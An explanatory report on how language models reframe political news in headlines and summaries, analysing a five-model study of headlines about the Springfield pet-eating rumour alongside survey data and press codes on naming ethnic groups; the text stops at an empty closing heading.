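# How AI-written headlines and summaries change the framing of political news, and whether this threatens freedom of thought

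## What is framing, and where does AI now write the news people read?

Framing is selecting and emphasizing details in a way that suggests what an event is about, who caused it and how to judge it. Every news headline frames its story to some extent, because ten words must leave out most of the article. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now write some of the headlines and summaries that people read instead of the article. Human-rights researchers have begun to ask whether this affects readers' freedom to form their own opinions.

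Suppose a city council votes to close a shelter. One newspaper runs the headline "Council votes to close shelter, leaving 120 without beds in January". Another runs "Council votes to close shelter after two years of complaints from neighbours". Both headlines are true, but someone who sees only the first will probably think the council has been harsh, while someone who sees only the second will probably think it has finally dealt with a nuisance.

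The standard definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), who wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning easier to notice, find meaning in or remember. The selection can promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their atheistic aggression as the wrong, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

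A frame need not have all four parts. The first Mill Street headline gives a problem (120 people with no bed) and a cause (the vote), and leaves readers to assign blame. In the second, the problem is the disturbance to the neighbours and the remedy is the closure. Neither headline mentions what the other leads with. Entman thought such omissions could matter as much as what a text includes, because people do not know enough about most political questions to supply the missing interpretation themselves. But he also pointed out that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on the audience. For example, the second headline will probably not persuade a reader who volunteers at the shelter.

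### Same fact or different facts

Equivalence framing puts the same fact in different words. In the best-known experiment, which Entman retells, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose A. In the next experiment, Kahneman and Tversky described the same options in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

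Emphasis framing puts different facts in front. According to *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (2025), an entry in the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Political Communication*, emphasis frames are not logically equivalent and focus instead on different aspects of the same matter. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *A Theory of Framing and Opinion Formation in Competitive Elite Environments*, give the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which politicians can present as a question of free speech or of public safety, and citizens' opinions of the rally may depend on which. The Mill Street headlines are a pair of this kind. (An equivalence pair for the same vote would be "Five of nine councillors back closure" and "Four of nine councillors oppose closure".)

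*Framing Theory*, an overview of the field, notes that emphasis framing is closer to real news coverage. It is also harder to judge. In the disease experiment the facts are identical, so any difference in the answers comes from the wording. But readers of the two Mill Street headlines have learned different things, so they can reasonably reach different opinions.

### Frame, error and slant

Neither Mill Street headline contains an error that a fact-checker could correct, such as putting the number of residents at 200. Entman argued similarly that human journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still leave most of their audience with one dominant reading.

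*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example of framing in a model-written summary. A human-written summary of a BBC article reported a study's finding that burgers and sausages in South Africa contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat. A model's summary of the same article described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. The word "scandal" turns a finding into a wrong that somebody has committed. A check on accuracy could let it through because it can be compatible with the facts.

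Slant is the left or right political lean of a text's wording and emphasis. The meat summary has a frame but no obvious slant. Neither does "Shelter vote splits mayor's majority", which presents the closure as a contest between politicians without favouring a side. Because a text can be accurate and still slanted, or inaccurate without slant, researchers have to score accuracy and slant separately. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) did this in an audit of the summary tools in three web browsers.

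### How a language model comes to write a headline

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, including news articles and their headlines. The program predicts each next token, and its billions of internal numbers are adjusted after comparison with the real token to make later predictions slightly better. At this stage it can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers tune it on examples of instructions with good responses. They also have people compare two responses to the same request, and train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. A user or a product then sends the model a prompt containing the article and an instruction such as "write a headline of at most twelve words". The model produces the headline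 one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the words already written. If the headline so far is "Council votes to close shelter", the next word can determine the frame, since "after" will introduce a reason and "leaving" a consequence. Unless the model first writes out some reasoning, there is no separate step for choosing the frame. Most products also add some randomness to the choice of token, so the same article and instruction can produce either frame.

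### Where readers meet this text

Some AI-written news comes from newsrooms. An editor can paste a story into a headline tool, get several candidates and rewrite one before readers see it. Pastorino and Moosavi describe models as widely used for news writing and headline generation, though they give no count. Newsrooms vary in how they check the output. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) tested five models on a single false campaign claim. They gave the lack of standard oversight as one reason to study political journalism.

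Elsewhere, the publisher has no control over the wording. Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet can summarise an open web page. Chatbots answer questions about the news, often from several articles at once, and search engines put a generated summary above the links. Phones condense news alerts into a line or two. Apple turned off its version of this feature for news apps in January 2025, after the BBC complained about a false alert carrying its name, and later brought it back.

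Search reaches the most people. In August 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,166 American adults. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Wang and Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten get news from search engines at least sometimes. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026), also based on the August polling, reports that 77% see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. The share who say they see them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59%, though Eddy notes that the rise may partly reflect people noticing them more. Fewer people read the summaries, with 60% of adults saying in a February Pew survey that they do and 30% that they do not (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

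These figures cover searches on all subjects, so they overstate how much *news* reaches people this way. Google turns off its AI Overviews for some news queries, particularly on breaking stories, and shows a row of publishers' articles instead, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its Digital News Report. That exception covers a good deal of news searching. In Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media*, a survey from December 2025, 28% of US adults said they typically go to a search engine first when news breaks. The Overviews do appear, however, for background questions about a running story. Someone who searches for the Mill Street vote on the night will mostly get headlines that publishers chose, but may get an AI-written account when searching a week later for the reasons behind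 it.

Chatbots are a much smaller channel. The Reuters Institute puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% in 2025. The figure is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, the most common use overall, and 34% get summaries, the most common use in Canada and the UK.

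It is unclear how fast the use of chatbots for news is growing in the United States. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported from the Reuters Institute's data that use was not rising there or in the UK. But *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults in Pew's August survey got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year before. The gap may be because the Reuters Institute measured use in a given week, while Pew measured use "at least sometimes". In both surveys, only a minority of people got news from chatbots. Pew found that 65% of US adults never do and 1% prefer to. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that just 8% of US adults were asking chatbots about that year's elections.

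### How often people stop at the headline

The frame of a headline or summary matters more because readers often don't go on to the article. Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed over 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 and found that people had shared around 75% of the links without clicking on them first. They did this more with politically extreme content and with content that matched their own politics. The researchers think social media users tend to read only headlines and blurbs, according to Penn State, Sundar's university.

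That goes somewhat beyond the data. The study counts people who share links, and people who scroll past may behave differently. Someone who shares a link without clicking on it may also have read the story elsewhere. Still, three quarters is a lot, and such feeds matter more now than they did then. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), a news story on the Digital News Report, reports that 54% of respondents across 48 markets use social media and video networks for news, compared with 51% who use news organisations' own sites and apps.

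*Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports that, in browsing data from March 2025, people searching on Google followed links to other sites less often when the results included an AI summary. This is a correlation, and the summaries may not be the cause, because searches that bring up a summary may more often be ones with a short answer, where fewer people would have clicked anyway.

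In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, the Global Investigative Journalism Network reported. More than half therefore do not regularly look at the source. These habits are self-reported, so the true share could be higher or lower. Among all respondents, the share who always or often click through is 4% for chatbots, 19% for search and 17% for social media. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news. Chatbot users who click through are more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify the news or find out more about its source.

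### Three baselines

Framing drift is a change of frame between a source text and the text a model makes from it, in any direction and whether or not the facts stay correct. Measuring it requires a baseline text to compare with the generated one. Xia and colleagues compared browser summaries with the full articles. Pastorino and Moosavi compared model summaries with human-written, one-sentence summaries of the same kind of BBC story. For a generated headline, the obvious baseline is the headline the newspaper printed.

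The choice can decide the result. Suppose a third newspaper covers the Mill Street vote, and there are four texts:

| Text | Wording or content |
| --- | --- |
| Original headline | "Council votes 5–4 to close Mill Street shelter" |
| Full article | Says early on that most residents are Venezuelan migrants; gives neighbours' complaints as the main reason, and cost as a lesser one |
| Human-written summary | "The council will close a shelter for Venezuelan migrants to save money" |
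| Model's headline | "Council votes to close Venezuelan migrant shelter after complaints" |

Compared with the original headline, the model has added a cause and identity terms, which are words that name people's ethnicity, nationality, religion, migration status or a similar trait. The full article largely supports both additions, because it names the group and gives the same main reason. The human-written summary uses the same identity terms but gives money as the cause, where the model gives complaints.

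Each baseline has a weakness. The original headline is the natural choice for a newsroom tool because readers would otherwise have seen it, but one editor chose it and may have left out something readers needed. A full article can support several frames, so a short text can be faithful to it and still use the most inflammatory one. A human-written summary is about the right length for a fair comparison, but a different editor on the same desk might also have written "after complaints".

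## What happened when five models wrote headlines for one disputed story?

During the US presidential debate of 10 September 2024, Donald Trump said that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' dogs and cats. He was repeating an online rumour about the town's Haitian community. The city's spokesperson, mayor and police all called the rumour unfounded, according to PolitiFact's fact-check, *Trump repeats baseless claims that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, are eating pets* (Cercone, 2024).

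Raman and colleagues gave 14 news reports about the episode to five language models and compared their headlines with the ones the outlets had published. The models named Haitians far more often than the outlets had, but by the researchers' measure they rarely changed a headline's political lean. For example, the New York Times ran "'They're Eating the Cats': Trump Repeats False Claim About Immigrants", and one model wrote "Trump Repeats Baseless Claim of Haitian Immigrants Eating Pets in Ohio". The researchers count this as preserving the original's slant, which seems right, although the model added the word "Haitian".

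### Articles, models and prompts

The researchers picked outlets using Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates news organisations for political lean and accuracy. They took six national outlets, three local papers in Ohio, four international outlets and the Haitian Times, which serves the Haitian diaspora and has no rating. To find an article from each, they searched Google for "haitians trump springfield pets" and kept news reports from 10 to 12 September, leaving out fact-checks and opinion pieces.

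Of the 13 rated outlets, six lean slightly left, three are neutral, and three lean slightly right. Only Fox News is rated "right", and none is rated "left". So the sample can show how models treat mildly slanted coverage, but it contains hardly any strongly partisan coverage.

The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, DeepSeek V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta. The researchers also tried xAI's Grok but dropped it because its output was rarely coherent.

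Each model received an article's text and an instruction to write a headline. Journalists would phrase that instruction in different ways, so the researchers varied three parts of it. They asked for Associated Press style or left the style open. They asked for a headline "that summarizes" the article or one "for" it. They described the headline they wanted as "clear, unbiased", as "factual, informative" or not at all. This produced 12 prompts (2 × 2 × 3). The researchers do not report results for each prompt separately, so readers cannot tell whether asking for an "unbiased" headline made any difference.

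Fourteen articles and 12 prompts give 168 combinations per model. The researchers do not report the total number of headlines, but some of their rates are smaller than 1 in 168, so they probably ran the combinations more than once.

### From headlines to labels

Two of the researchers read 120 of the generated headlines and all 14 originals, and answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each. They noted, for instance, whether a headline mentioned the group's ethnicity, and whether it described Trump's statement as false or as racist. They also placed each headline on a five-step scale from right to left. Their yes-or-no answers agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.802. (Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

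For the full set of headlines, the researchers replaced the human reading with a keyword search. The word "Haitian", for example, is a good sign that a headline mentions ethnicity. The search results matched the researchers' own labels 78.6% of the time. Of the headlines the search marked "yes", 77.4% also had a human "yes" (the precision), and the search found 81.3% of all the human "yes" labels (the recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.793.

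About one label in five was wrong. That is a high error rate, but it is an average over questions, some of which are much easier for a keyword search than others. Checking whether a headline contains "Haitian" is simple, but a headline can signal that a claim is false in dozens of ways. The identity counts are therefore probably more reliable than the correction rates.

### The left-right axis

The researchers measured slant using text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program they chose turns each headline into 768 numbers, or a point in a space with 768 dimensions. "Mayor defends shelter closure" and "Mayor stands by decision to shut shelter" would be close together in that space, and a football result would be far from both.

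Closeness reflects every aspect of meaning, though, and not only politics. The researchers needed a direction in the space that runs from left to right, and they built one in five steps:

1. They described headlines by their labels (calls the claim false, mentions ethnicity and so on) and worked out which pattern of labels went most strongly with left-leaning coverage. This was the left pole.
2. For the right pole they took the pattern with the greatest Manhattan distance from the left one. Manhattan distance adds up the differences label by label, so with yes-or-no labels it is just the number of labels on which two patterns disagree.
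3. They trained a small neural network to predict a headline's embedding from its labels.
4. They fed the two poles into this network and got two points in the 768-dimensional space, which stand for an imaginary far-left headline and an imaginary far-right one.
5. They drew a line through the two points and projected every real headline onto it, meaning that they found the spot on the line closest to the headline. That position is the headline's partisanship score.

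If *l* is the far-left point, *r* the far-right point and *h* the headline, one standard way to write the projection is

score(*h*) = (*h* − *l*) · (*r* − *l*) / |*r* − *l*|²

which gives 0 at the left pole and 1 at the right pole. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with *l* = (0, 0), *r* = (4, 3) and *h* = (2, 1). The score would be (2×4 + 1×3) / 25 = 0.44, slightly left of the middle.

The researchers tested the scores against their own left-right ratings and found a fairly good rank correlation of 0.759, where 1 would mean that both put the headlines in the same order. They report exactly the same figure for the agreement between the two human raters, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake in one of the two numbers.

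A bigger problem, I think any reader of the method would agree, lies in step 2.

The right pole is whatever looks least like left-leaning coverage, and isn't based on right-leaning headlines. If left-leaning outlets tended to call this claim false or racist, then a "far-right" headline is one without those words, and the axis partly measures how firmly a headline rejects the claim. Raman and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that embeddings may capture the politics of a broad topic such as immigration better than the politics of one event. Word-based cues to slant correlated with the human ratings at 0.853 for the original headlines, but only at 0.444 for the models' headlines.

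### How often the models corrected the claim

The researchers sorted headlines into three groups. Some explicitly correct the claim by stating that it is false. Others correct it implicitly, discrediting it without directly calling it false, as in "Ohio Leaders Deny Claims of Haitian Migrants Eating Pets". The rest mention or imply the claim without correcting it. Averaged over the five models, 53.3% of headlines had an explicit correction, 28.2% an implicit one and 18.5% none.

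| Model | Explicit | Implicit | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 20.4% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% |

Claude corrected the claim explicitly most often, but GPT-4o wrote slightly fewer headlines that left it uncorrected. Raman and colleagues single out Claude as the strongest performer.

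The 18.5% of headlines counted as uncorrected include some very different ones. "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets" repeats the rumour with no hint that it is false, and an editor should reject it. But the researchers' examples also include "Findlay Mayor Says City Managing Growing Haitian Population Amid Springfield Controversy", which does not mention pets.

The researchers don't report how the human headlines did on the same test, but they do list the originals, of which there are only 14. By their definitions, four (29%) contain no correction, those from Fox News, the Columbus Dispatch, the Toledo Blade and Russia Today. Six contain an explicit correction, or seven if the Cincinnati Enquirer's "Local officials say it's not true" counts. On this rough comparison, the models corrected the falsehood at least as often as the journalists did.

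### How often the models named Haitians

The same list gives a baseline for identity terms. Only two of the 14 original headlines mention Haitians, and one of those is from the Haitian Times. Seven contain "immigrant" (counting "anti-immigrant"), four contain "migrant" as a separate word, and the Reuters headline mentions no group.

Raman and colleagues report how much each term's frequency changed between the original headlines and the generated ones. Adding those changes to the baseline gives the models' approximate rates, provided that every article counts equally:

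| Term | Original headlines | Change, by model | Implied rate in models' headlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethnicity ("Haitian") | 2 of 14 (14%) | up 58 to 69 points | 73% to 83% |
| "Immigrant" | 7 of 14 (50%) | up 15 to 24 points | 65% to 74% |
| "Migrant" | 4 of 14 (29%) | down 4 to 11 points | 17% to 25% |

The rise in ethnicity terms is the largest effect in the study, and it is similar across developers. The increase was 68.6 points for DeepSeek's model, 68.4 for Claude, 67.2 for Llama, 66.3 for GPT-4o and 58.2 for Gemini.

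The drop in "migrant" looks real, but it is mostly a switch to "immigrant". Because "immigrant" contains "migrant", a careless search would count every "immigrant" as a "migrant", and "migrant" could never be the rarer word. That does not seem to have happened, since "migrant" is rarer for all five models in the researchers' separate count of uncorrected headlines. Raman and colleagues interpret the drop as a move away from neutral language towards terms that are specific to a group or emotionally charged. That seems too strong for a change from "migrant" to "immigrant", though it fits the addition of "Haitian" better.

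Sometimes other parts of the framing changed too. The Toledo Blade's headline was "Findlay works to embrace immigrant community as Ohio becomes center of discussion". The generated headline about Findlay's mayor, which presumably comes from this article, describes the city as "managing" a "growing Haitian population". It presents the newcomers as something for the city to cope with rather than as people to welcome.

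### Identity terms in uncorrected headlines

The researchers were especially worried about headlines that named the rumour's target without correcting the rumour. They counted identity terms only in uncorrected headlines, so the last column below multiplies each model's ethnicity rate by its share of uncorrected headlines to show how common the combination was across all its headlines.

| Model | Ethnicity | "Immigrant" | "Migrant" | Uncorrected and mentions ethnicity, as share of all headlines |
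| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 72.8% | 62.4% | 15.3% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71.8% | 44.1% | 41.3% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 51.0% | 41.4% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.9% | 65.3% | 25.8% | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.1% | 38.6% | 36.4% | 17% |

Raman and colleagues draw attention to Claude's 72.8%, the highest ethnicity rate in this group. But Claude left few headlines uncorrected to begin with, so it produced the worrying combination less often than any model except GPT-4o. Llama produced it most often. (The researchers also describe GPT-4o as having the lowest rate for "migrant", when their own figures put it highest, just ahead of DeepSeek.)

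The paper suggests that Claude tends to emphasize ethnicity more when it fails to correct the claim, but the paper's numbers suggest the opposite. Using the baseline of two in 14, Claude mentioned Haitians in about 83% of all its headlines, compared with 73% of those that failed to correct the claim. The other four models also mentioned Haitians often overall but less often when they failed to correct the claim, and the gap was large for GPT-4o, at about 81% against 52%.

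### Partisan shift and framing shift

Raman and colleagues compared each generated headline's partisanship score with the original's to find changes in slant. If the original scores 0.4 and the line between left and right is at 0.5, a generated headline at 0.2 would amplify the left lean, and one at 0.6 would flip it. They found statistically significant amplification in 3.0% of cases and significant flips in 0.2%. The generated headlines' scores correlated with the originals' at 0.758, so a headline's lean mostly carried over.

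| Model | Amplification | Flip | Framing shift | Fidelity to article | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.531 | 0.716 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.535 | 0.741 | 0.043 |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.486 | 0.737 | 0.134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.8% | 0.1% | 0.546 | 0.726 | 0.057 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0.529 | 0.735 | 0.069 |

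The examples suggest that even these few cases are not all partisan in the ordinary sense. As an example of amplification, the researchers cite the Reuters story "At debate, Trump shares falsehoods about pet-eating, infanticide" (Ulmer, 2024). A model's version began "Trump Makes False Claims, Spreads Viral Misinformation During Debate With Harris" and then mentioned the moderators' fact-checks. The story reports near the top that Trump made numerous false assertions and that the moderators corrected him several times. The model's headline is more emphatic than the original but a reasonable summary of the article.

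In the paper's example of a flip, the Columbus Dispatch's headline was "Springfield Haitians, other residents respond to being at center of immigration debate", and the model's was "Trump's Unsubstantiated Claims About Haitian Immigrants Spark Controversy in Springfield". The model's headline changes the frame by making the story about Trump instead of the residents. It is less clear that the original leaned right, or that the headline's politics reversed. The original doesn't criticize Trump's claim, which may be enough to put it on the right of this axis.

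There are also reasons to be cautious about the low percentages. The researchers do not name their significance test or explain where on the axis left becomes right, and both choices affect the counts. They also have no category for softening. A headline that moved from strongly left to mildly left would count as preserving the original's lean, so the study cannot show whether the models made the coverage more moderate. A single article accounts for about 7% of a model's headlines, so all of Gemini's amplification could come from one article.

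The framing-shift score is meant to catch changes unrelated to left and right. In embedding space, it compares the direction from the article to the original headline with the direction from the article to the model's headline. The score is low when the two directions are similar. Gemini had the highest score (0.546) and GPT-4o the lowest (0.486).

These numbers are hard to interpret. Raman and colleagues give no formula for the score and no margin of error, and the five models' scores are close together. More importantly, they give no human comparison. Two editors who wrote headlines for the same article might also score around 0.5, in which case the models would be doing nothing unusual.

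Fidelity, the cosine similarity between a headline's embedding and the article's, hardly varied between models. Diversity, the average distance between the headlines a model wrote, varied more, and was about three times as high for GPT-4o as for DeepSeek. The researchers also calculated "tension," which ranks the original headline's distance among those of the generated headlines for the same article. Tension was highest for Claude, at 0.374, and they take this as a sign that Claude reinterpreted the stories more than the other models did.

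### How much the identity result depends on the baseline

The models could have taken the word "Haitian" from the articles. BBC's *Ohio leaders dismiss claims of migrants eating pets*, one of the 14, has "migrants" in its headline and "Haitian immigrants" in its first sentence. A model that condensed that sentence into a headline would add "Haitian" and "immigrant" and remove "migrant", which is the pattern in the study. The Associated Press story, which ABC News carried as *Trump falsely accuses immigrants in Ohio of abducting and eating pets*, also has "Haitian immigrants" in its first sentence. The focus-group story at Fox News, *Trump claims migrants killing pets in Ohio town*, has "Haitian migrants" in its opening, and Ulmer's Reuters story mentions the Haitians in its third paragraph.

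The other articles very likely mention Haitians too, because the researchers found them by searching for the word "haitians". If all 14 do, the models left the term out of 17% to 27% of their headlines even though the article used it. The models amplified the identity term compared with the original headlines, but not compared with the full articles. Which comparison matters more depends partly on whether readers needed to know which group was involved.

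The original headlines are also a small and possibly unusual sample. Other newsrooms did name Haitians that week:

- CBS News' *Trump, JD Vance repeat baseless claim Haitian immigrants are eating pets*
- Reinstein and Demissie (2024), in *Trump pushes false claim that Haitian migrants are stealing and eating pets*, for ABC News
- Garcia (2024), in *Ohio's GOP governor dispels Republican claims that Haitian migrants are eating pets*, also for ABC News

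Adding these three headlines would raise the baseline from 2 in 14 (14%) to 5 in 17 (29%). They weren't randomly selected either, so 29% is no better as an estimate of what journalists generally did, but the change shows how much a few headlines can affect the baseline. Even if the 14 headlines had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 40%. The models' 73% to 83% is well above that range, so the finding that they named Haitians more often than headline writers did would probably hold in a larger sample, though the exact size of the gap might change.

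Raman and colleagues noticed that each model's headlines for a given article were very similar, so a hundred of them are closer to one observation than to a hundred. In effect, the study has only 14 cases. The models' rates correspond to naming Haitians in about ten to twelve of those cases, while the outlets named them in two.

All 14 cases also concern the same unusual event. The rumour was specifically about Haitians, which is an obvious reason to include the word in a one-line summary of the main facts. Ethnicity would usually be a side detail in a story about a bus crash or a tax fraud, and the Springfield data don't show whether models would put it in the headline of such a story.

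### Whether anyone has repeated the count

Developers have since released models newer than all five, and the results may not apply to them. No published study appears to repeat the Springfield count with newer models, or with real headlines about a different event.

The closest thing to such a comparison is a test of Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications and messages on Apple devices. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that its summaries of 200 generated news stories mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity 53% of the time when the person was White, 64% when Black, and over 80% when Hispanic or Asian. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* shows two summaries of the same text, in which the model kept the ethnicity of a "hispanic man" and dropped that of a "white man".

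This is a different measurement. The stories were artificial, there were no human-written summaries for comparison, and Apple's model is small, with roughly three billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In The Decoder's example, the source already mentioned the ethnicity, so the model could only keep or drop it.

But the AI Forensics test varied the ethnic group, which Raman and colleagues could not do with a single event. In the Springfield headlines, the models may have written "Haitian" because the rumour made no sense without it, or because they tend to keep some groups' ethnicity and omit others'. The Apple results make the second explanation more plausible, at least for a small model. Someone could test which explanation is right by giving current models the same 14 articles twice, once as published and once with the Haitians changed to, say, Norwegians.

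## When does naming a group inform readers, and when does it mislead them?

Naming a group informs readers if the group's identity helps explain what happened, but misleads them if it hints at a connection the facts don't support. Newspapers had rules about this before language models wrote headlines, and most of those rules are based on whether the detail is relevant. They are much clearer about when to leave a group out than about when a report has to name one, and a model can wrongly name a group or wrongly omit one.

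### Five operations on an identity term

In the Springfield headlines, the models mainly added an identity term that was already in the article. A headline writer can also replace a term, move it to the front, delete it or invent it. The Mill Street shelter, where most residents are Venezuelan migrants, can illustrate all five:

| Operation | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding | "Council votes to close Mill Street shelter" | "Council votes to close Venezuelan migrant shelter" |
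| Replacing | "Shelter for Venezuelan migrants to close" | "Shelter for illegal immigrants to close" |
| Moving to the front | "Council closes shelter used by Venezuelan migrants" | "Venezuelan migrants lose shelter in council vote" |
| Deleting | "Council closes shelter for Venezuelan migrants" | "Council closes homeless shelter" |
| Inventing | An article about a fight near the shelter, which doesn't identify anyone | "Venezuelan migrants arrested after fight near shelter" |

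Inventing a term is always an error, and a check against the article should catch it. Replacing the article's own term may also be one. Calling people "illegal immigrants" implies a legal status that the article may not support, while "Latin American migrants" would be true but vaguer.

Adding, moving or deleting an identity term can leave every fact correct. Counting identity terms, as the Springfield study does, cannot detect a move, because the term appears once in both versions.

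None of these operations consistently favors one political side. Moving "Venezuelan migrants" to the front of a headline about a lost shelter probably makes readers more sympathetic to them, while doing the same in a headline about a burglary would make readers less sympathetic.

### What the press codes ask

Many American newsrooms follow the stylebook of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency. AP's *Why we will lowercase white* quotes its advice to "consider carefully when deciding whether to identify people by race". According to that advice, race is often irrelevant, and drawing needless attention to it can look like bigotry. Kutztown University's *KU Style Guide* reproduces the entry, which also lists occasions when race is pertinent. Writing Explained's *AP Style Race*, which summarizes an older edition, lists groundbreaking events, such as the election of the first black US president,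 and searches for a suspect or missing person, if there is a credible and detailed description. Under AP's guidance, newsrooms should remove the reference to race once the police have caught or found the person.

So a detail that is relevant on Monday can be irrelevant by Wednesday, after an arrest. This is a problem for AI summaries, because a model that summarises Monday's article on Wednesday may have no information about the arrest. The Radio Television Digital News Association's *Guidelines for Racial Identification* (2026) makes a similar exception for American broadcasters, advising them to pass on police emergency alerts, such as those for abducted children, exactly as they receive them. If a phone's summary of such an alert left out the description, the person would be harder to find.

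The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association, took a more general approach in its earlier code, SPJ (2014), which has no explicit relevance test for identity. SPJ asks journalists to avoid stereotyping, to balance the public's need for information against potential harm, and to "take special care not to misrepresent or oversimplify" when they promote, preview or summarise a story, which is most of what an AI headline tool does.

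SPJ's members approved a revised code in October 2026, with 93% in favour. SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026) lists machine-generated content and the representation of marginalized perspectives among the subjects the code addresses. An August draft replaced "give voice to the voiceless" with "Counter the unfair marginalization of those with less power" (CJR, *Revising the Ethics Code*, 2026). The drafters avoided the term "AI" because they thought it would become outdated, and they made journalists responsible for their work whatever tools they use.

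German newsrooms have much more detailed rules. Guideline 12.1 in Presserat's *Publizistische Grundsätze (Pressekodex)* (2025), the German Press Council's code, deals with crime. Journalists should not normally mention that a suspect or offender belongs to an ethnic, religious or other minority, unless there is a justified public interest in doing so. They should also remember that a mention "could" stir up prejudice. (This is a prediction about readers, and the guideline gives no evidence for it.)

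Presserat's *Praxis-Leitsätze Richtlinie 12.1 des Pressekodex*, a set of practice rules for the guideline, lists seven circumstances that can justify naming the group:

- The crime is especially serious or unusual, such as murder or terrorism.
- A larger group committed it, and a considerable share of them have a common origin. The example is New Year's Eve 2015–16 in Cologne.
- The suspect's biography matters to the story, as with a refugee who committed similar crimes on the way to Germany.
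- The report is about a link between a type of crime and a group.
- The suspect used the structures of the group to commit the crime, such as a clan's code of silence.
- Belonging to the group changed how the authorities treated the suspect. For example, a judge might order custody because a foreign citizen could more easily flee abroad.
- People involved in the trial made an issue of it, as when a defence lawyer asks for leniency because of the group's traditions.

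The Presserat also gives three warning signs: a newsroom may be stereotyping or disparaging a group, using the group's name merely as a stylistic device, or giving the name undue prominence, for instance by putting it in the headline or repeating it. Neither public curiosity nor hearsay justifies naming a group, and journalists remain responsible for the decision even if the police named the group first.

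Most British national and local newspapers follow a code written by the Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026). Under clause 12, they must leave out details of an individual's race, colour, religion, gender identity, sexual orientation, illness or disability "unless genuinely relevant to the story". Nationality and migration status are not on the list. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces the code, and its policy officer Tom Glover explains in *How Clause 12 (Discrimination) works* that this clause has no public interest exception.

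The rulings show what IPSO means by relevance. In its handbook for editors, the Editors' Code of Practice Committee (2026) describes a court report in Brighton's Argus headlined "Man with one leg had child porn". This breached the code because the man's disability had nothing to do with his conviction, even though the wording wasn't insulting.

IPSO decided the other way when a British citizen complained that coverage of his trial had called him "Zambian". He had lived in Zambia until he was seven and played for its youth football team, and the newspaper had covered his selection years before. In another case, a newspaper story about money allegedly missing from a charity fundraiser mentioned that a woman used a wheelchair. IPSO called such questions "finely balanced", but accepted the reference because the woman had built a public profile around both her disability and the fundraiser.

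In the Zambian case, it helped that the newspaper had explained the connection. The Presserat also thinks it useful if readers can tell from the report why the newsroom named a group. A headline has little room for such an explanation. "Zambian footballer on trial" might be acceptable above an article about the man's career, but a phone's lock screen would show the label without the explanation.

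### Where the codes agree and differ

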